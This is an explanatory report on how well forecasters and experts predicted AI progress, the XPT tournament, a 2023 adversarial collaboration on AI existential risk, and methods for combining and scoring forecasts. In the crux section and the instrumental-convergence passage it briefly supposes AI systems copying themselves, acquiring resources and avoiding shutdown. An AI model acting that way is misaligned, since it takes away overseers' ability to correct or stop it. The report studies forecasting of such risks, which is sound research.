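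Some respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, so the respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it.

### Was it the people, the deadline or the questions?

Expecting fast progress doesn't seem to be why the AI Digest crowd's forecasts came closer than LEAP's. Within the crowd, those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse than the rest, though the difference could be chance. The crowd may have done well because its members follow AI news closely, as nearly everyone who subscribes to a newsletter on AI progress does, but the survey had no comparison group that didn't follow the news closely.

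A one-year deadline should also make forecasting easier, but it can't be the main reason here, because some of LEAP's worst misses had equally short deadlines. The programming forecast covered about a year and was wrong within weeks, and the forecast for METR's measure covered eight months. A short deadline does limit how wrong a forecast can be, which may explain why no AI Digest forecast missed as badly as the 2054 forecast for mathematics.

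FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison, because both polls asked about it. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest crowd forecast 40% for the end of 2025. In the summer of 2025, Todd told LEAP to expect 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel went lower. LEAP's panelists expected less even though they had about eight months of extra news and were forecasting a year further ahead. The later deadline should have raised their forecasts, so the difference must lie in who answered or in what they had just seen. Many of the AI Digest's respondents answered right after a large jump in the top score. The 24% they saw was OpenAI's own figure, and Epoch AI's tests later put o3 at about 19%.

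The choice of questions explains why the same people, forecasting to the same deadline in the AI Digest survey, did well on benchmarks and badly on revenue. Most benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, which limits the error of a forecaster who expects rapid progress and guesses high, while revenue has no such limit. Respondents also had a public record of scores for each benchmark, but few reliable figures for private companies' income. Readers will therefore overestimate how well respondents foresee AI's effects on the world if they judge by a poll made up mostly of benchmark questions.

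### Why were so many forecasts too low?

#### Straight lines

Todd blames part of the error on forecasters expecting progress to be linear. Early on, raising a benchmark score from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as raising it from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points next will guess far too low. Todd says correcting this and other mistakes made later forecasts more accurate.

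But the shape of the curve doesn't explain the largest errors. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 19% with o3 to 41% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two points gives 63% at the end of 2026. The odds of a correct answer had roughly tripled, and tripling them again gives 67%. The two estimates differ by only four points, and both are far below the actual 94%. LEAP's programming forecast doesn't look like a straight-line error either. The median expert expected the odds to triple between 2026 and 2030, which gives the curve a reasonable shape but makes the growth much too slow.

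The revenue forecasts show the same pattern. Most of the AI Digest's respondents who explained their forecasts seem to have multiplied earlier revenue by a growth factor, often assuming that it would double or triple each year. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025.

#### Old starting points

The revenue forecast was also too low because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given $21.8 billion. The outdated figure and the low growth rate therefore contributed about equally to the miss.

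Outdated starting scores caused more error on FrontierMath, where forecasts of the same score rose by about 40 points after people saw o3's result. Some of that rise was reasonable, since o3 also showed that a new way of training models worked. METR's measure doubled while LEAP's survey was open. Benchmark records jump whenever a company releases a stronger model, so any figure in a questionnaire can be out of date within weeks. Organisers could reduce this error with little effort by asking people how fast they expect a score to grow and then applying the answers to the latest figure.

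#### The same information

A starting figure that the organiser gives everyone is also a source of correlated error. LEAP's three groups differ greatly in what they know about AI, yet their median forecasts for METR's measure at the end of 2026 were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours. All three groups had seen the figure of 1.5 hours. They may agree mainly because each roughly doubled that number, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. Nobody has tested this by giving some panelists an older figure, which would be easy in a poll of this size.

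Company leaders, who can see models before release, were the only group to overestimate progress slightly. Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. They may have come this close because they knew more, or they may always talk up their products and have been lucky that progress was fast.

#### No special failure?

These errors may not need an explanation specific to AI. Grace and colleagues note that forecasting is hard in general and that experts in many subjects do it poorly. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster than its older trend for about a year, and nobody could tell whether that would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the older rate and the newer one, which was a sensible hedge. If progress had slowed again, the same forecasts would have been too high.

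The misses on mathematics, programming and revenue are also correlated, which supports this defence. Faster progress in AI would cause all of them at once, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. Forecasters have also made the opposite error. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated SWE-Bench scores and public concern, and RAND's experts in 1964 expected high-IQ machines by 2000.

The argument is less convincing because the recent misses were not the first. Superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress on three benchmarks in the XPT of 2022, before the trend Todd describes had begun. Long-range forecasts have also tended to move toward earlier dates. According to Grace and colleagues, Metaculus users' median date for AGI went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, after AI Impacts' date for AI being able to do every task had become 13 years earlier. Forecasters who react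 fully to news should be as likely to move their next date later as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that people react too little.

A reader might then adjust new forecasts upward, much as one could correct Brier's forecasters for predicting too much rain. But Brier had 85 forecasts to work from, while AI has had only two or three periods of surprise, with errors ranging from a few points on one benchmark to 28 years on another question. The direction of the correction is therefore much clearer than its size.

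## What happened when forecasters and experts argued about AI risk at length?

Superforecasters and experts who argued about AI risk for months disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. The Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs LEAP, organised two such debates. The first, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), covered many threats to humanity. In the second, a 2023 adversarial collaboration, 22 people with opposing views discussed only AI for eight weeks.

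### The persuasion tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, swaps these two numbers, but Hadshar's table has answers from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.) Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on threats such as nuclear war and disease.

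Participants first made forecasts alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, they then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone discussed the questions again. In the fourth, participants could read another team's summary of its reasoning before making a final forecast.

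Rewarding accuracy was difficult because no forecaster would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), written shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed tournaments that would score short-term accuracy and try new ways to advance long-term debates. The XPT offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and scored better the closer they came. It also offered prizes for persuasive written reasons.

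Reciprocal scoring encourages people to think carefully if they expect others to do the same, but it also rewards knowing the group's opinions. Participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. For example, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. This would favour the lower estimates if people who score well this way are also better at forecasting the distant future, but nobody has been able to check this. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may just be because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

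#### The final forecasts

The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

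The experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds even among the most active participants. The students in Zurich, by contrast, had given much more similar answers to factual questions after just seeing one another's answers.

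The superforecasters did not dismiss the risk from AI, although their 0.38% estimate was low. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, but only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

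Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how an organiser asks for them. The institute found that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed opinions. Even a much smaller effect could matter, since the two groups' forecasts of extinction differed by less than a factor of ten.

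### How accurate were the two groups?

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

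On AI, however, the experts were less wrong. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Actual outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
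| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In each case, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better results on AI don't prove that they had better judgement in general.

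Both groups underestimated AI even after months of discussion, as the wide polls did. But taking the median of everyone's forecasts still improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical participant, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the top sixth if scores follow a normal curve.

Even so, the median did not beat a simple formula that extended current trends, and it only weakly outperformed one that assumed nothing would change. Individual forecasters beat neither. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The trend formula can't be applied to a question about extinction in 2100, because there is no trend to extend.

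The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With so few questions, spread over AI, energy and weapons, the institute could easily have missed a weak link. For now, though, the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are little reason to prefer their 3% estimate to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

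### Complaints about the debate

Several participants thought the XPT had been a poor test of persuasion. In *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. They had asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, but he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

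McCluskey also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely at the evidence against this. McCluskey's main success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, after which the problem seemed more solvable.

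Other participants blamed the format. Laird had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and wanted to arrange calls. Another participant often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. They also found other people's notes hard to read, because many had written them in a hurry, and never got to know their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many superforecasters had fewer experts to argue with as the tournament went on.

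Alexander concluded that even a smart person probably could not absorb an unfamiliar argument about AI in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. If so, a longer and more focused debate should have brought the two sides closer.

### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

The institute tested this in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

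This time the central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics read essays that argued for the risk and questioned specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators joined most of the calls and ran an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

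| Forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but not all of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's new model at the time. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the sceptics' mean moved away from the concerned group's.

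### Cruxes and the value of information

Much of the project went into finding cruxes, which here meant questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and chose four for about an hour's work.

The participants forecast how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person must believe if it didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their forecast falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their forecast rises to 29.7%. Weighted by how likely they are, the two must average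 out to the current forecast:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If the average came to 20% instead, the person would already expect to lower their forecast, and should do so now.

A good crux has to be both uncertain and important. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen is a poor one, because people expect to learn little by waiting to see. To combine likelihood and importance in one number, the researchers calculated each question's value of information. Their figures match a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a yes/no event with probability p, it is

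H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty (H) is greatest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The value of information is how much someone expects their uncertainty to fall once they know the answer. With base-10 logarithms, H is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%. The expected uncertainty after the answer is therefore 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264 = 0.231, a reduction of 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.244, so the crux has about 5% of the value of that knowledge.

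This example represents the median concerned participant's best question. The median sceptic's best question had about 10% of the maximum value, but sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, a question of that value would have a 20% chance of raising the forecast to 3.37% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.41%.

#### What the cruxes were

For some of the events, the table gives each group's median forecast of how likely the event is, and of how likely existential catastrophe is if the event does or doesn't happen. The medians can come from different people, so the rows don't average out exactly as the example does.

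| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
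| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The METR question was the most useful for bringing the two sides together. The researchers expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. If METR found nothing by 2030, the concerned group would worry a little less.

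For each side, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. If leading safety researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts. Each group may be deferring to friends and colleagues, but Rosenberg et al. think it more likely that each expects its own experts to change their minds only for a good reason.

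Some popular topics were nearly irrelevant to the forecasts. The typical participant on either side would not change their forecast if US growth sped up or a new law required AI models to be tested. A yes on the mathematics question would also change forecasts little, although both groups thought it unlikely. AI's solutions to famous open problems in 2026 probably settle that question as a yes, which the sceptics had thought more likely than the concerned group did. Rapid progress of the kind that surprised respondents to the wide polls need not bring the two sides closer on risk.

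### Why did they still disagree?

#### Did they misunderstand each other?

The two sides probably did not disagree mainly because they misunderstood each other. At the end of the collaboration, each side summarised the best arguments for and against the risk, and its summary of the opposing case largely matched what the opponents had written. For example, the concerned participants correctly listed the sceptics' points that killing everyone is very hard and that arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical. Most participants on each side were satisfied with the other group, though three concerned participants and one sceptic were not.

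Ignorance of the arguments may matter more among experts who have never joined such a debate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics in the collaboration knew the idea well and named it as one of their opponents' best arguments.

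The collaboration was also a hard test of persuasion. The organisers chose the sceptics because their forecasts had stayed below 1% in the XPT, and the group's median of 0.10% was lower than that of superforecasters in general. People who have already heard and rejected the arguments are harder to persuade than people who haven't. The result is therefore better evidence about committed opponents than about how an undecided superforecaster would respond to 80 hours of reading and discussion.

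#### Did they expect different things by 2030?

The concerned group and the sceptics sometimes gave very different estimates. On the METR question, the concerned group's estimate was 25 times the sceptics'. But most of their disagreement about AI risk would remain whichever side's estimates turned out to be right.

Arithmetic limits how much any one question could achieve. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their forecast will later rise above 1%, because their possible future forecasts have to average 0.1%. The METR question also looks weaker in percentage points than in relative terms. If METR found the abilities, the concerned group's median forecast would go from 250 times the sceptics' median to 25 times.

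The researchers also asked about one event at a time. Several warning signs together might persuade a sceptic when none would alone, but nobody forecast the effect of such a combination. The project's 5% is the most that any one of its questions could achieve, and different questions might do better.

#### Did they disagree about speed?

Opinions about the pace of change explain much more of the disagreement. Both groups were about 90% sure that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

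The two sides came much closer when they forecast over a thousand years and counted a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one such outcome, and the sceptics gave 30%. Both the period and the outcomes changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Another question suggests the period matters more. When asked for the chance that AI would kill over 60% of humanity by 2100, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics said 1%.

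The XPT's follow-up survey shows a similar pattern. Among participants who answered it, the AI experts' median forecast of extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' (2% against 0.225%). Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the medians were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 7% and 3%. Assuming AGI and extending the deadline each raised the superforecasters' estimates proportionally more than the experts'.

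#### Different views of the world

The disagreement about speed seems to come partly from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary of an interview with Ezra Karger of the institute, reports that the two sides also differ on whether people can coordinate to regulate AI and on how well the world withstands disasters.

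These assumptions determine which side bears the burden of proof. The sceptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong, so each extra step made it less likely, while the concerned group thought survival required many things to go right. The sceptics also distrusted multi-step theoretical arguments, which the concerned group was more willing to rely on. More theory was therefore unlikely to persuade the sceptics, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would.

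Other evidence also suggests that the two sides have different beliefs about how the world works. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, classified the premises behind each side's position on existential risk. Claims about cause and effect made up 29% of all premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of all premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Value judgements were not similarly overrepresented among the root disagreements.

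In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from nuclear weapons and disease. This could reflect a general belief that the world is fragile, or a habit of giving unlikely events higher probabilities, such as 1% where someone else would write 0.01%. An argument specific to AI can't explain the pattern.

#### Motives and social circles

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed because nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which is consistent with people being more careful when they expect to be scored. They also overestimated how much risk others saw. However, someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after several more decades of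 progress would also make extreme forecasts only for the long term.

Social circles may also have played a part. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who agreed to spend months debating existential risks, and didn't drop out, may also be unusually open to strange ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often. It wondered whether personality affects views on AI risk, but hasn't tested this.

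The explanations with the most support are the differences over speed and over what counts as good evidence, because they appear in participants' own answers. Limited discussion may have weakened the XPT, but most of the gap remained after eight weeks of much closer discussion.

### What they got out of it

The collaboration made the disagreement much more specific. Before it, critics could reasonably suspect that superforecasters hadn't heard the arguments, or that experts had talked only to people who agreed with them. The collaboration showed that both sides thought powerful AI was likely this century, but disagreed about how quickly it would take control, whether it would turn against people, and how well society would respond. They were also closer on whether the risk was worth attention, with one sceptic saying, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

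It also produced a list of warning signs. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, though they put the chance of this at about 0.25%. The concerned group would lower theirs from 25% to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about it agreed on a theoretical way to make AI safe. Both groups put the chance of such a solution at 5%, but it would not change the sceptics' forecast. For a government that wants to know what news would change each group's mind, these answers are more useful than either group's overall forecast.

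People who only read the results sometimes changed their forecasts more than the participants did. Astral Codex Ten describes how Alexander reluctantly lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, from 33% to between 20% and 25%, after seeing the XPT's forecasts.

Most of the collaboration's questions and many of the XPT's resolve in 2030. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answers will show which side forecast the decade better, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should count when judging each side's forecasts for 2100.

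## How can deep disagreement about unprecedented events be summarised?

By the end of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Suppose an organiser wants one forecast from two camps of equal size, and every member gives their camp's median.

| Formula | Combined forecast |
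|---|---|
| Mean | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 2 | 0.03% |
| Median | Anything from 0.12% to 20% |

With 11 people in each camp, any number between 0.12% and 20% could serve as the median, because half the forecasts are below it and half above. Software usually reports the midpoint, which here equals the mean. Adding one more sceptic would move the median to 0.12%, while adding one more concerned person instead would move it to 20%. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but with two equal camps it mostly depends on whom the organiser recruited.

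### What each number assumes

The mean is right if one camp has the correct probability and each camp is equally likely to be correct. The mean hardly depends on how small the sceptics' figure is. If they said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the mean would still be 10%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%.

That sensitivity is a weakness when people can't judge tiny probabilities reliably. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, reports the institute's test of answer formats in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. If each median is combined with a forecast of 20% from another camp, switching from percentages to odds lowers the mean from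 12.5% to 10%, but lowers the geometric mean of odds from 10% to 0.013%.

The geometric mean suits two camps that have read the same evidence and misjudged it by equal factors in opposite directions. For it to be right here, the sceptics' odds would have to be 14 times too low and the concerned camp's 14 times too high. Nobody has shown that the errors balance like this. Someone who accepts 1.7% as the risk in effect gives the concerned camp an 8% chance of being right, since 0.08 × 20% + 0.92 × 0.12% is about 1.7%.

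Extremizing gives a probability lower than either camp's because it counts their forecasts as separate evidence against the event. It also requires a base rate to move the forecast away from, and there is no agreed one.

### When to publish all the answers

A cost-benefit calculation needs one probability, and the mean is the easiest to defend because its assumption, that the two camps are equally likely to be right, is easy to state and change. A reader who thinks the concerned camp has a 30% chance of being right can replace 10% with 6%, but only if they know that there were two camps and what each one forecast.

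For a quantity, the pooled distributions that Murphy and colleagues use would show the split as two humps. For a yes/no event, pooling gives only the mean probability, which hides the split. Their way of dividing total variance into uncertainty and disagreement would also be misleading here, because it would attribute only 11% of the variance to disagreement, although one camp's forecast is 167 times the other's. The organiser has to show the individual answers, preferably on a scale where 0.1% and 1% are easy to tell apart. If there is no room for that, the quartiles, which are 0.12% and 20% in this example, would at least show the split.

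### Why nobody can score these forecasts

If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the sceptics will get an almost perfect Brier score, but the concerned camp's 20% forecast will also score well, at 0.04. An observer who had thought the camps equally likely to be right should then put the sceptics' chance at only about 56%, because the concerned camp also gave survival an 80% chance. To favour the sceptics by 20 to 1, the observer would need forecasts on 14 comparable risks, none of which materialised. Distinguishing a forecast of 0.12% from one of 1.2% with the same confidence would take 276 such risks.

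Prediction markets don't solve the problem because they can only pay out on events that people can observe, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A contract that pays if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone certain that it will happen, so its price would stay near zero whatever traders believed.

Forecasts about policies are unscorable for another reason, which is that nobody sees what would have happened under a different policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, consider asking how many Americans would die of Covid with a mask mandate and how many without one. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still forecast more deaths with a mandate, because governments tend to impose mandates when an outbreak is bad. Asking people to assume that the mandate starts immediately and everything else stays the same avoids this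 problem, but nobody can observe both outcomes.

### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its distant questions, scores forecasts against other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong records, splits them into separate groups, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

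But forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also converge on answers other than their best estimates. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after thorough research. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If the others know that one member always does thorough research, and expect such research to lead everyone to the same number, then 500 million is the only stable answer. The method therefore needs at least some people who care about being right for its own sake.

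#### How it did in tests

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions that resolved within a month, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and Covid cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), and a third by lottery. Compared with the lottery group, the typical error was 0.19 standard deviations smaller in the accuracy group and 0.18 smaller in the reciprocal group. On a second measure, which also counted people's ranges, reciprocal scoring was better than the lottery but worse than paying for accuracy, by a small but statistically significant margin.

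This was a favourable test. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the participants were predicting a separate expert panel rather than one another, so the experiment was closer to a simpler method called proxy scoring. The superforecasters on that panel were also competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so their forecasts had a connection to the truth that forecasts about 2100 would lack.

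Karger and colleagues' second study was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from Covid, and earned more for coming close to the other team's median. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both expected the largest benefit from a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Their combined forecast was that it would save over 40,000 lives in 2020. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

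The combined median forecast for total deaths was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, but the United States recorded almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in 2021 by the end of September. Both teams had drawn on published epidemiological models, so they could agree closely and still share a large error.

#### The reward for conformity

Under reciprocal scoring, someone who uses information the other group lacks will lose money. In the earlier example, experts share one piece of evidence worth 2 and hold private pieces worth 1, −3 and 4, so each expert's best prediction of another's report is 2. They could all report 2 and earn the full prize, although the truth is 4.

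Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make information hard to keep private. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But their own teams had about a dozen members, so the chance would be 28%. An unpublished result inside an AI company might be much harder to find, and if each of the 50 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, the whole team would miss it 95% of the time.

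Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

When there are two opposed camps, the answer depends largely on which camp participants are predicting. A concerned participant trying to match the sceptics should say 0.12%, and a sceptic trying to match the concerned camp should say 20%. Both would score well, but neither side would learn anything about the risk. The method may be more useful for finding skilled forecasters early. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 resolved questions to tell skill from luck, and suggests that comparing people's forecasts with each other could identify good forecasters sooner.

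### The LEAP scenario question

LEAP used other people's opinions in a different way. It described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came closest, so LEAP asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, a forecast of opinion that readers can easily mistake for a 23% chance of rapid progress.

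The first version of the report, in November 2025, presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, for example, does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, works through the difference with an example. A hypothetical expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and expects the panel to judge it imperfectly. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the most common answer and expects 49 of 57 panelists (86%) to choose it. If progress is not rapid, the expert thinks "rapid" has a 20% chance of being the most common answer and expects 13 of 57 (23%) to choose it.

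| What the question asks for | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | – | 23% |
| Chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common answer | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% | 36% |
| Expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" | 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 23% | 37% |

(titotal gives the last figure as 35%, but it works out to 37%.) LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share.

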